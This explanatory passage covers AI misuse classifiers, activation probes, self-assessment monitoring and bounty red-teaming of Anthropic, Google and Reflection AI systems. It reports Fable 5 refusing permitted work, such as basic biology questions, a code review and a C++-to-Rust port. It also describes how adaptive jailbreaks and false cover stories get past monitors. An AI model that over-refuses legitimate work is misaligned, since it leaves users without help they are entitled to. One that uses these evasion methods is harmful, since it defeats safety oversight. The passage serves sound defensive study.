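Test scores for guard models can also mislead an operator. Test sets usually contain a much larger share of harmful items than real traffic does, because a test with only a few couldn't reliably measure how many the model misses. A guard model that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless text would look accurate in such a test, but it would interrupt 20,000 of every million harmless exchanges.

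### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose an assistant handles a million exchanges, 10 of them harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. That false-alarm rate is about as low as the total flag rate Cunningham and colleagues reported for their final system.

The classifier will catch 9 or 10 of the 10 harmful exchanges. It will also flag about 500 harmless ones, since 0.05% of 999,990 is almost exactly 500. The share of flags that are right is

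9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 500) ≈ 1.9%

About 98% of the classifier's flags are false alarms, even though it correctly passes 99.95% of harmless exchanges, because harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to one. Statisticians call the share of exchanges that are harmful the base rate.

Better detection would barely help, because even if the classifier caught all 10 harmful exchanges, only 2% of its flags would be correct. Fewer false positives would help much more, but for half the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless exchange in 105,000. The base rate matters just as much. If 1,000 of the million exchanges were harmful, about two-thirds of the original classifier's flags would be correct. Nobody knows how many exchanges are harmful on a real service, because the harmful ones that a classifier misses are unflagged, just like the harmless ones.

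An operator that closed the account behind every flagged exchange would punish about 50 innocent users for each guilty one. It could instead send the 510 flagged exchanges to a more accurate but more expensive classifier, which it could afford to run on so few. Or it could have a weaker model answer them, so that a false alarm harms the user less.

The average false positive rate also doesn't show who receives the false alarms. Suppose 1% of the million exchanges concern biology and all 500 false alarms occur in those exchanges. The false positive rate for biology would then be 5%, a hundred times the average. A biologist who sends 20 messages a day would be interrupted about once a day, while most other users would never notice the classifier.

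Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what each kind of error costs. If a request has probability p of being harmful, blocking it is worthwhile when

p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

If an operator considers a miss 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to block any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. Nearly all the requests it blocks could then be innocent, and blocking them would still be correct by its own standards. But the decision is only as good as the operator's estimates of how bad each error is and how likely the request is to be harmful, and people can disagree about all of these.

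### Fable 5 and its wide safety margin

Anthropic faced this choice when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which the company offered only to selected organisations because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to distil the model into a competing one. A flagged request went to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic at first meant to keep another restriction, on help with AI research, invisible to users.

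Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. For Fable 5, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. The company said it no longer trusted a narrow block because it worried that well-funded groups might want help with very risky research, and because its models had become much better at practical scientific work.

As an example, it described a test on adeno-associated viruses, which doctors use to deliver gene therapies. The model had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Anthropic had not trained its models for this task, but its Mythos 5-class models did better than sophisticated models built specifically for proteins. This skill is useful for developing gene therapies and could also be useful for designing dangerous viruses.

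In August, Anthropic wrote that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5 for everybody by weeks or months. A broad classifier was quicker to deploy and let programmers and office workers use the model in the meantime. The company expected the broad classifier to frustrate biologists but judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

The fallback strengthens this argument because an answer from Opus 4.8 is usually better for the user than a refusal. Each false alarm therefore does less harm, and the operator can justify more of them.

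Anthropic's cybersecurity rules, which it published in more detail in July, are the clearest example of a safety margin. They divide requests into four groups.

| Group | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by breaking in, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access |
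| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, translating code into more secure languages | Allow, though some blocks will occur |

The safety margin consists of the blocked requests in the last two groups. Anthropic would prefer to allow many of them, but only requests that look clearly safe get through.

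When the classifier blocks a request from the second group, however, it is doing what Anthropic wants. Under the company's rules, blocking a professional tester is not a false positive, so false-positive counts that follow those rules exclude it.

### What users complained of

Some false alarms were absurd. The day after the launch, a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the weaker model answered instead (*Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, 2026). The question worked normally soon afterwards. The writer judged Fable 5's filters "almost certainly stricter" than those of any other leading model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

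Security researchers reported similar trouble. *Блокує безпечні промпти* ("Blocks safe prompts", 2026), from the Ukrainian site InternetUA, summarises complaints collected by TechCrunch. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force team wrote that Fable rejected anything even indirectly connected with cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche of the start-up Tolmo reported that it would not do an ordinary code review. He said the system treated requests for secure code as security work instead of good programming practice.

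Anthropic's published designs do not filter by keyword, although Suiche thought the filters did. The permitted rules in *Constitutional Classifiers* were partly meant to prevent classifiers from behaving that way. But a trained classifier with a very low threshold can still look like a keyword filter to users, because it flags even a weak association with a forbidden subject.

Rob Patro, who maintains salmon, a widely used program for analysing RNA data, made a more detailed complaint in *Fable is not a useful model* (2026). He describes asking Fable 5 to plan how to translate the program from C++ to Rust. He had written detailed instructions and tests. The system flagged the request at once and offered to send it to Opus 4.8.

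It is unclear which classifier reacted, because the task was programming but the subject was biological data. Rust's main attraction is that it prevents many common security flaws, and Anthropic lists "translating code into more secure languages" as a benign use. Patro had already translated other programs with Opus models, so he could still get help, but the new model offered him nothing more.

These stories show what kinds of requests went wrong but not how often. Anthropic reported that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct flags, and a session can contain many exchanges, so it is not comparable with the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues reported.

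Independent tests show more clearly how uneven the effect was. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), from DeepLearning.AI, reports results from the testing company Vals AI. Fable 5 scored 75.14% on the company's overall index when refused questions were passed to Opus 4.8, and 74.92% when refusals were counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change lowered its score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th.

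The difference means that for more than a third of the science questions, Fable 5's classifiers blocked the question and Opus 4.8 then answered it correctly. These are exam questions with known answers, so hardly any can have been dangerous. A user who looked only at the overall index would not have noticed a problem.

The same article also gives results for Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer, harder tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself and 17.6% of those where the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8, which passed 15.8% of the test on its own. The diverted tasks may have been easier or harder than the others, so the gap is only a rough guide. The weaker model was nearly as good on exam questions, but on demanding work the user seems to lose much of the new model's improvement.

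The critics' best argument is that false alarms fall mainly on scientists and security professionals, whose work Anthropic itself names among the most valuable uses of AI. Anthropic considers a false alarm a minor problem because another model takes over, but these users have the most use for a stronger model. If they turn to other companies' models, the classifier no longer protects anyone from their requests, and the benefit of their work with Fable 5 is lost too.

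The argument is weaker against a temporary margin. Suiche himself thought it sensible to launch with the strictest limits and relax them over time, since a company cannot take back a dangerous answer. Then it matters how quickly the limits improve and whether they improve for the people they affect most.

### The August rewrite

Fable 5 returned after the export controls with a new cybersecurity classifier, described in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). This classifier flagged more harmless coding requests than the old one. The large reduction in false alarms came on August 7 and was in biology.

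Anthropic started by rewriting the classifier's constitution, as Sharma and colleagues' design would suggest, so that its rules described harmless uses in detail. The company then asked internal and external experts for comments and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could now ask about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork with far fewer interruptions, and doctors and nurses could get more help with clinical questions.

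If the tests of the old and new classifiers used a similar mix of requests, about 85% of the old classifier's fallbacks came from requests that the new one lets through. Anthropic considers most of those requests harmless, so the great majority of biology fallbacks at launch were probably false alarms. This fits the base rates, and Anthropic had said as much in advance.

It is harder to judge how much the change reduced safety. Anthropic says the new classifier draws finer distinctions between harmless and dual-use requests. The company also shows the classifier's boundary moving into what used to be the safety margin, and a narrower margin normally lets a few more harmful requests through. Anthropic checked that the classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use content, but its announcement gives no miss rate. Without one, an outsider can't tell how much of the 85%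 came from finer distinctions and how much from accepting more risk.

Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The rewrite helped students asking what a protein is much more than researchers designing one.

The wording of a dual-use request is weak evidence of intent, so Anthropic vets people like that researcher instead. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology requests.

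## Can a classifier reuse the model's own computation?

A text classifier has to process a whole conversation from the start, even though the model it guards has just processed the same text. This made Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers expensive to run, and more capable ones would cost even more. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every exchange with a language model as capable as the guarded one could double the cost of the service.

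A probe avoids most of this computation by applying a short formula or a tiny neural network to the guarded model's activations. Anthropic has also reused the guarded model itself by asking it to assess the conversation it has just had.

### A weighted sum at every token

The simplest probe is linear. At each token t, it multiplies every activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

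zₜ = w · aₜ + b

pₜ = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

Here aₜ is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and pₜ is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. A score z of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a score of 3 gives 95%, and a score of −3 gives 5%. For example, if there were only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1, the score would be (1.5 × 2) + (0.5 × −1) − 1 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 82%.

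Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much computation a probe takes on a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. The probe does one multiplication and one addition for each activation, which comes to 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters does about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token, which is over 20,000 times as many.

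Such a small formula can work only because the guarded model has already done the difficult work of interpreting the text. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that probes could match monitors built from medium-sized language models with about a millionth of the compute. In earlier work at Anthropic on detecting jailbreaks, a linear probe did only about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the guarded model's size. Retraining the guarded model's last few layers as a classifier worked better than a separate classifier a quarter of the model's size, but takes more compute than a probe.

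Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe on activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. They tested it on about 7,000 existing exchanges from human attackers whose work was not in the training data. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, almost as few as with a classifier built from Haiku 4.5, which is much larger than the probe. Probes that used fewer layers did worse. However, these attackers had not been able to practise against the probe, and it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

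### Why a harmless opening should score as harmless

A probe has to score an answer while the model is still writing it, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. This causes a problem when a harmful and a harmless exchange begin the same way.

Suppose two answers open with the same paragraph on ventilating a laboratory. One then explains how to make a nerve agent and is labelled "harmful", while the other describes a school experiment and is labelled "harmless". If every token counts equally in training, the probe is trained on the shared paragraph once with each label, and predicting a 50% chance of harm minimises its total loss, even though the paragraph is harmless in both answers. A probe that made this prediction might block the second answer before it reached the experiment, or the operator might have to set the threshold so high that real attacks would pass.

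Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave each token a weight that grows with its score:

loss = Σₜ wₜ × BCE(y, pₜ), where wₜ = e^(zₜ/τ) / Σₛ e^(zₛ/τ)

BCE is the same error measure Sharma and colleagues used for their output classifier, and y is the label for the whole exchange. The constant τ, set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores.

If the ventilation paragraph scores −4 and the nerve-agent instructions score 2, each token of the instructions gets e⁶, or about 400, times as much weight as a token of the paragraph. The probe can then score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, even though the exchange is labelled harmful. In the harmless exchange, the same rule puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring token, so training lowers the score of the token most likely to cause a false alarm. Weighting tokens by how far their scores are from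 zero in either direction would not work, because it would penalise the probe for giving the harmless opening a strongly negative score.

The other change was to average the scores over the last 16 tokens before computing the loss. If one stray token scores 8 and the 15 before it score −2 each, the average is about −1.4, and the probability stays at around 20%. A passage that scores 3 on every token still averages 3. Shorter and longer windows both worked less well. In live use, the system replaces the window with an exponential moving average, which it updates with each new score, so it does not have to store the last 16.

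The two changes worked better together than either did alone. They also worked better than gradually shifting to the highest score so far, as Sharma and colleagues did when training their output classifier.

### How the cascade saves computing

In the production system, the probe scores every exchange as the model writes. When its score exceeds a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a text classifier built from Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores:

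z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −4, the final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, or a probability of about 33%. The final score still includes the probe's score because the probe and the text classifier make partly different mistakes.

Anthropic ran this system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% overall, so the classifier cleared about 99% of what it received. The probe can therefore have a low threshold that catches more attacks, because most of its false alarms use only a little extra computing and never reach the user.

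The table compares the systems that Cunningham and colleagues built. It sets the computing used by their version of the older design at 100.

| System | Relative computing | Flag rate on real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade that starts with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

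The often-quoted 40-fold reduction compares the exchange classifier with the final cascade, and only part of it comes from the probe. The first 5.4-fold reduction came before the probe was added, and an updated classifier with a more efficient serving pipeline gave a threefold reduction on its own.

The probe cut computing by a further factor of eight, which follows almost exactly from the paper's figures. The first of the cascade's two text classifiers read all traffic and used about 77% of the computing. Replacing it with a probe that uses almost no computing leaves 23% of the cascade's 27.8, or 6.4. The larger classifier also checked only 5.5% of traffic instead of about 10%, which lowers 6.4 to 3.5.

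The flag rates give no sign that the probe reduced false alarms on ordinary traffic, though it did reduce the compute needed. The paper contrasts a flag rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but its own version of the older design flagged only 0.073%, and the cascade of text classifiers flagged less than the one with a probe. These small differences may reflect changes in traffic between the measurements.

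Anthropic's probe looks for jailbreak attempts from the start, whereas OpenAI's first stage for GPT-5 in 2025 checked only the topic. According to the model's system card, which Cunningham and colleagues quote, the first tier of its monitor was "a fast, topical classifier model" that determined whether content related to biology. Only biology-related content went on to the second tier, which used more compute. Recognising a topic is easier than recognising harm, so the first tier can be simple. But it sends every biologist's ordinary questions to the second tier, and it may miss a request that disguises its subject.

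OpenAI has since also begun using probes. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that monitors the company's internal use of its models for misaligned behaviour. Activation probes form the lowest layer, followed by a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, and people who respond.

### Long inputs and the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. After training on short prompts, the probes did badly on long ones. This is a serious weakness because a real user may paste in an entire code base.

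Averaging scores across tokens can hide a harmful request in a long prompt. Suppose 20 tokens of a prompt ask for malware and score 5 each, while every harmless token scores −1. The average is 2 in a 40-token prompt, which indicates harm, but −0.88 in a 1,000-token prompt, so the same request passes.

Some probes use attention to give more weight to the tokens that seem most informative. This helps, but the result is still an average over the whole text, and Kramár and colleagues found that such probes raised too many false alarms on long inputs. Their remedy, MultiMax, replaces the average with a maximum:

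score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the output of a small neural network that processes the activations at token j, and vₕ is one of several learned lists of weights, each of which can respond to a different sign of harm. The probe takes the highest score for each list anywhere in the text and adds up these maxima. In the malware example, the highest score is 5 at both lengths.

Taking the maximum has the opposite problem, because a longer text gives more chances for a harmless token to score high by accident. The probe that Kramár and colleagues finally selected takes averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. Cunningham and colleagues reached a similar solution from a different starting point.

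Kramár and colleagues report that the obvious alternative, training on long prompts, gave similar results but took more than ten times the resources, because moving so many activations in and out of memory took so long. They improved the results further by training the same probe from many random starting points and keeping the best. They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes and tests variations of a program, to search for new designs, and one of these outperformed the established types of probe.

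Their cascade differs from Anthropic's in having two thresholds:

- if the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, the prompt passes;
- if it is at or above the upper threshold, the system treats the prompt as harmful without a second check;
- if it is in between, a language model decides.

This saves computation on the clearest attacks as well as on harmless traffic, but if the probe gives a harmless request a very high score, the system can block the user with no second check to correct the error. Anthropic's design runs another check on every high score.

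The selected probe had an error rate comparable to that of Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using the probe and passing 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error rate than using either classifier alone, although the margin of error was wide. The error rate here is a weighted mix of misses and false positives, with the most weight on false positives for prompts unrelated to cybersecurity. A safety team more concerned about misses might choose a different probe.

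Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker sees what gets blocked and tries again. They doubt that anyone can easily reduce it. Google nevertheless uses probes informed by this work in Gemini. That can make sense, because the probes need very little compute and many people who misuse a model will not keep searching for a prompt that works. But a probe alone is not an adequate defence against those who do keep searching.

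### A probe for long agent sessions

A coding agent can take hundreds of steps, some harmful and some not, and an operator may want to stop it at a particular step without ending the session. Alfano, Stein and colleagues built a probe for this purpose at Reflection AI (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026). It guards the company's 501-billion-parameter model, Beam.

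The probe has about 350,000 parameters. It takes 5,120 activations from one layer, condenses them into 64 numbers and uses these to update a running memory of 128 numbers. Each score can therefore depend on earlier tokens in the session, but scoring a new token takes the same amount of computation however long the session is.

Alfano and colleagues also changed the labels. A language model divided each recorded session into chunks, each a separate request, action or explanation, and answered a fixed series of policy questions about each chunk. If the possible lines of reasoning led to different answers, the chunk got no label. The training set contained over a million labelled chunks from real use, outside suppliers and an automated attacker that the researchers built to produce examples of misuse. Otherwise identical probes trained on whole-session labels were slightly better at recognising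 harmful sessions but much worse at finding the harmful part.

Their paper compares the design with probes from other developers.

| Developer | Processing of each token's activations | How the probe combines tokens | What one training label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Weighted sum | Moving average | One turn of a conversation |
| Google | Small neural network | Highest average over a short window | A whole conversation or prompt |
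| OpenAI | Small neural network | Attention with decay, which favours recent tokens | One turn of a conversation |
| Reflection AI | Small neural network | Running memory | One request, action or explanation |

The researchers set the thresholds so that the probe would flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. In the test set, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large language model that applied a written policy to the text.

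That gap overstates how much more misuse the probe would catch. The probe detected 94.1% of the sessions that contained any harm, and Kimi K3 detected 92.6%. The probe's advantage was in locating the harm within a session. It also flagged more of the harmless chunks (10.8% against 7.2%), although the researchers examined some of these flagged chunks from harmful sessions and thought many were mislabelled. The comparison also favoured the probe because it had learned from the same labelling process that produced the test answers, while Kimi K3 had no special training and only one attempt at each chunk. On isolated requests, Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than the probe when few false alarms were allowed.

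A 5% false alarm rate would be unacceptable in a commercial service, but the harmless sessions in the validation set were difficult. The same thresholds flagged 18 of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions (0.56%). A stricter setting flagged only three, but it reduced detection of harmful chunks on the main test set from 93.1% to 65.0%.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had worked against Beam. The share of all recorded attempts that succeeded unflagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker had originally succeeded at least once on 77 of 88 harmful tasks, and the probe missed at least one success on 16 of those. The attacking program had never received feedback from the probe. Given what Kramár and colleagues found, a determined attacker who did receive it would probably do considerably better.

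### What a probe costs in practice

The number of arithmetic operations in a probe is a poor guide to the overhead it adds to a live service. The serving software must copy activations out of the model as it runs and match them to the right user. If the probe is meant to block content, the software must also hold each token until the probe has scored it.

Alfano and colleagues measured this with Beam running on four graphics processors and 64 people using it at once. Running the probe on one of these processors cut the number of tokens produced per second by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving the probe to a fifth processor reduced the loss to 0.6%, the figure in the paper's abstract. But the operator has to pay for the fifth processor, so output per processor falls by about a fifth. Sharing is cheaper unless the additional processor can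 serve several copies of the model.

Operators also need reliable software to run probes. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library that runs them inside a standard serving engine. A probe can run inline, where it can stop the answer before the next token, or alongside the model, where it adds no delay but only observes. If an inline probe takes too long, the operator has to decide whether the system lets the answer continue unchecked, which an attacker might exploit, or blocks it, in which case a technical fault causes a false alarm.

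A probe is also limited to the model it was trained on. Its weights are fitted to that model's activations, and a new model's activations are organized differently, so the developer has to train and test a new probe with each release. A text classifier can often stay in place when the model changes. A company that rents access to somebody else's model usually cannot use a probe, because it cannot see the activations.

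### Asking the model to assess the conversation

Probes use the model's activations but not the rest of its abilities. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) introduced Anthropic's self-assessment, which uses the whole model. After each answer, the system adds a short hidden instruction asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the user asked for something potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence reason.

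This takes little extra compute because a language model stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens in a KV cache as it writes. The cache is still available when the answer is finished, so the model has to process only the new instruction and its own short reply. According to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the reply takes about ten tokens and the whole procedure adds less than 2% to the computation.

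On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of those it rated high priority, at a false positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier was a language model with written instructions, so these percentages measure agreement with another model. A harmful conversation that both missed would not count as a miss, and one that only self-assessment caught would count as a false positive. Since June, self-assessment has in fact uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

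A false positive rate of 1% is too high for blocking and leaves reviewers with a lot to read, but the priority score lets them start with the most serious cases. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic also groups the flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with repeated serious flags to its safety team. This revealed one customer with over 100,000 violations involving child abuse, and a group using Claude Code to automate romance scams.

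Claude needed training to do this well. Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, wrote example assessments following the full safety rules, and Claude learned to imitate them. The loss covered only the assessments, so that Claude would not also learn to reproduce the harmful conversations that preceded them. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Claude for flagging the right conversations, naming the right kind of harm, reporting refusals correctly and giving priority scores close to Mythos Preview's.

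More capable models also detect more harm. Across four models of different sizes, the share of harmful conversations flagged rose from about 16% in the smallest to 96% in the largest, again at 1% false positives. The 96% is higher than Fable 5's 78%, so the tests presumably used different conversations or models. When the researchers removed all examples of fraud from the training data, the model still flagged at least 80% of fraud cases. A probe learns only from its labels, so the ability to recognise kinds of harm missing from the training data may be the best reason to use a classifier larger than a probe.

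### Can a fooled model judge itself?

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that having a model review its own conversations is circular, because the role-play or false story that persuaded it to cooperate may persuade it again. A small moderation model may understand less, but it is isolated from that role-play or story.

This depends on what the jailbreak did. Some attacks get a model to answer a request that it can still identify as harmful. Self-assessment could catch these, because the hidden instruction is to classify the request, which Claude has been separately trained to do, rather than to help the user. Other attacks make the request look legitimate, for example by posing as a security company testing its own client. O'Shei's objection is strong in these cases, because the false story is still in the conversation, and a model that uses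 context better may be more likely to accept it than a small classifier.

The overall figure of 78% cannot settle the objection, because many of the conversations it covers may have involved no jailbreak, and Claude will have refused outright in some of them. A direct test would measure the share flagged among conversations in which a jailbreak had already worked.

The closest result seems discouraging. 凤凰网 reports that when Anthropic tested self-assessment to block attacks in real time, the attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, so about two-thirds of the attacks that would have worked without it still succeeded.

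O'Shei's explanation would account for this result, but so would the report's explanation that a blocked attacker learns which wording triggered the system and can keep changing it. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to hide the verdicts from the attackers and count how many successful attacks the model flagged.

Anthropic also hides the verdicts from users when it uses the method, so an attacker cannot tell which attempts the assessment flagged. Repeated misuse gives the assessment several chances to catch the same user. If it missed 22% of harmful conversations at random, it would miss all five conversations by one user only about once in 2,000 cases. But the misses will not be random if the user tells the same convincing story each time, because a story that deceives the model once may well deceive it in all five conversations.

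Hidden review can still prevent most of the damage from a scam or a hacking campaign, because these usually take many conversations, but it comes too late if a single answer contains the step someone was missing to build a weapon.

Probes share part of this weakness. If a false story changes how the model represents a request, it also changes the activations that reach the probe, even though the probe is only a weighted sum and can't be persuaded directly. In Anthropic's cascade, the text classifier behind the probe has its own parameters and training, so whatever misled the guarded model does not necessarily mislead the classifier. O'Shei likewise expects companies to keep self-assessment for subtle misuse spread over several messages and to pair it with fixed controls that the model cannot bypass.

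## How often do testers get past the classifiers?

Someone who wants a harmful answer can look at each refusal, change the prompt and try again. A fixed set of old attacks can't adapt this way, so Anthropic pays people to attack its guarded models and counts how often they succeed. They rarely do, but with so few successes the count depends heavily on chance. Experts working for the British government reported in 2025 that they had found a way past every system they had tested.

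### How a bounty test works

Testers join through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for people who find security flaws. Anthropic gives them access to the guarded model and a list of harmful questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The list had ten questions in the first programme and eight in the later ones. Each tester looks for a single strategy that gets detailed answers to as many questions as possible, and earns more for each question answered.

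Sharma and colleagues chose this goal because making such a weapon takes many steps, and a person without training would need reliable help with nearly all of them. In their simplified model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the rate the best tester in the first programme achieved. The chance of getting detailed answers for all the steps in a ten-step process is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The model assumes the steps are independent and equally hard, which they won't be, and a real attacker could fill some gaps from other sources.

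A language model grades testers' answers against a rubric, a list of points that a detailed answer should contain. Cunningham and colleagues build the rubric for each question from the answers of a model without safeguards. A tester's answer passes if it scores at least half of that model's average. The researchers count a strategy as a high-risk success if it passes on at least six of the eight questions, and as universal if it passes on all eight.

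The grading of testers' reports is imprecise. Sharma and colleagues found that testers with the best-scoring reports mostly exploited the rubric instead of defeating the classifiers, for example with long answers that collected points but were of little use. An answer with half the points may also lack the one detail that matters. Both faults make the classifiers look weaker than they are, though the researchers say that grading errors could also make them look stronger.

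### The first programme and the public demonstration

Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants to the first programme, and about 183 took an active part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours on it (90% range 3,242 to 7,417). The testers knew how the system was designed, and most could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed. The top reward was $15,000.

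None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report succeeded on more than five.

This prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and a classifier that blocks that much is bound to stop many attacks. The researchers also ran a random tenth of the testers' prompts on different versions of the system. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model with no safeguards, 14% with refusal training, 2% with an input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The 16% figure is surprisingly low, probably because testers had reworded the questions so much that the answers no longer contained the harmful details. A later version that refused far less traffic stopped even more of the same attacks, but the testers hadn't designed them to beat that version.

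In February 2025 Anthropic let the public try to get past its classifiers with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 exchanges on the challenge. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their strategies universal and another borderline.

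Two features of the demonstration helped the attackers. They could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by following the instructions in the answer. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a live service, it could retrain them and investigate people who keep triggering them.

Testers found no universal jailbreak of the prototype in 4,720 hours, while testers of the demonstration found them at a rate of one per 3,700 hours. This is only weak evidence that the prototype was stronger, because at the demonstration's rate, testers would still find none in 4,720 hours about 28% of the time.

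### Four later systems

Cunningham and colleagues ran bounty tests on each of the four systems they built while developing Anthropic's current design. The last column of the table, calculated from their counts, gives successes per million queries and the range of underlying rates consistent with each count.

| System | Guarded model | Queries | High-risk successes | Of these, universal | Successes per million queries (95% range) |
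|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 18.7 (10–32) |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 8.8 (1–32) |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 8.8 (3–21) |
| Cascade that starts with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 5.1 (0.1–28) |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and had one high-risk success, which the tester reported took 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues call this system the most robust of the four, and the order of the rates supports this. But the ranges are so wide that the order of the last three systems means very little.

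The one success observed in the final test is consistent with a wide range of average successes per test. If equally good testers repeated the test many times and averaged one success, some tests would still produce none and others three. The usual 95% range for the average runs from about 0.03 to 5.6. If the average were 5.6, testers would find one success or none only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were near 0.03, they would find any at all about equally rarely. The true rate could be anything from one high-risk success per 310 hours of testing to one per 69,000.

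If the final system were exactly as easy to get past as the cascade of two text classifiers, testers would expect 1.7 successes in 198,000 queries and would find one or none about 48% of the time. The count is therefore practically no evidence that adding the probe made the system more robust. It is consistent with the more modest claim that the probe greatly reduced computation without making the system obviously weaker.

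Even the contrast between 13 successes and one is weak evidence that the new system is more robust, because the old system received three and a half times as many queries. If the two were equally robust, a split at least this favourable to the new one would still occur about 15% of the time. The evidence is stronger when the three later systems, which all judge an answer along with its prompt, are counted together. They had eight successes in 993,000 queries. If they were only as robust as the old system, a gap at least this large in their favour would occur only about 4% of the time. This is moderate evidence that the exchange design helps.

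These calculations assume that each success is independent of the others. If one skilled tester found several related weaknesses, the real uncertainty is larger.

The tests also differed in ways that a formula can't correct for. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the old ones, with their rubrics, to practise on, which probably made the testers more effective. Anthropic also stopped charging testers for queries out of a fixed credit, which may have encouraged careless attempts. Careless attempts lower the success rate per query without making the system any stronger. Finally, Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and cut the pay for narrower attacks, so a tester who could answer six questions had less reason to stop there and report it.

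The guarded model also changed between systems. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much for the first two, because earlier results suggested that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. A more capable model could still matter if it can follow a disguised request that the classifier doesn't understand.

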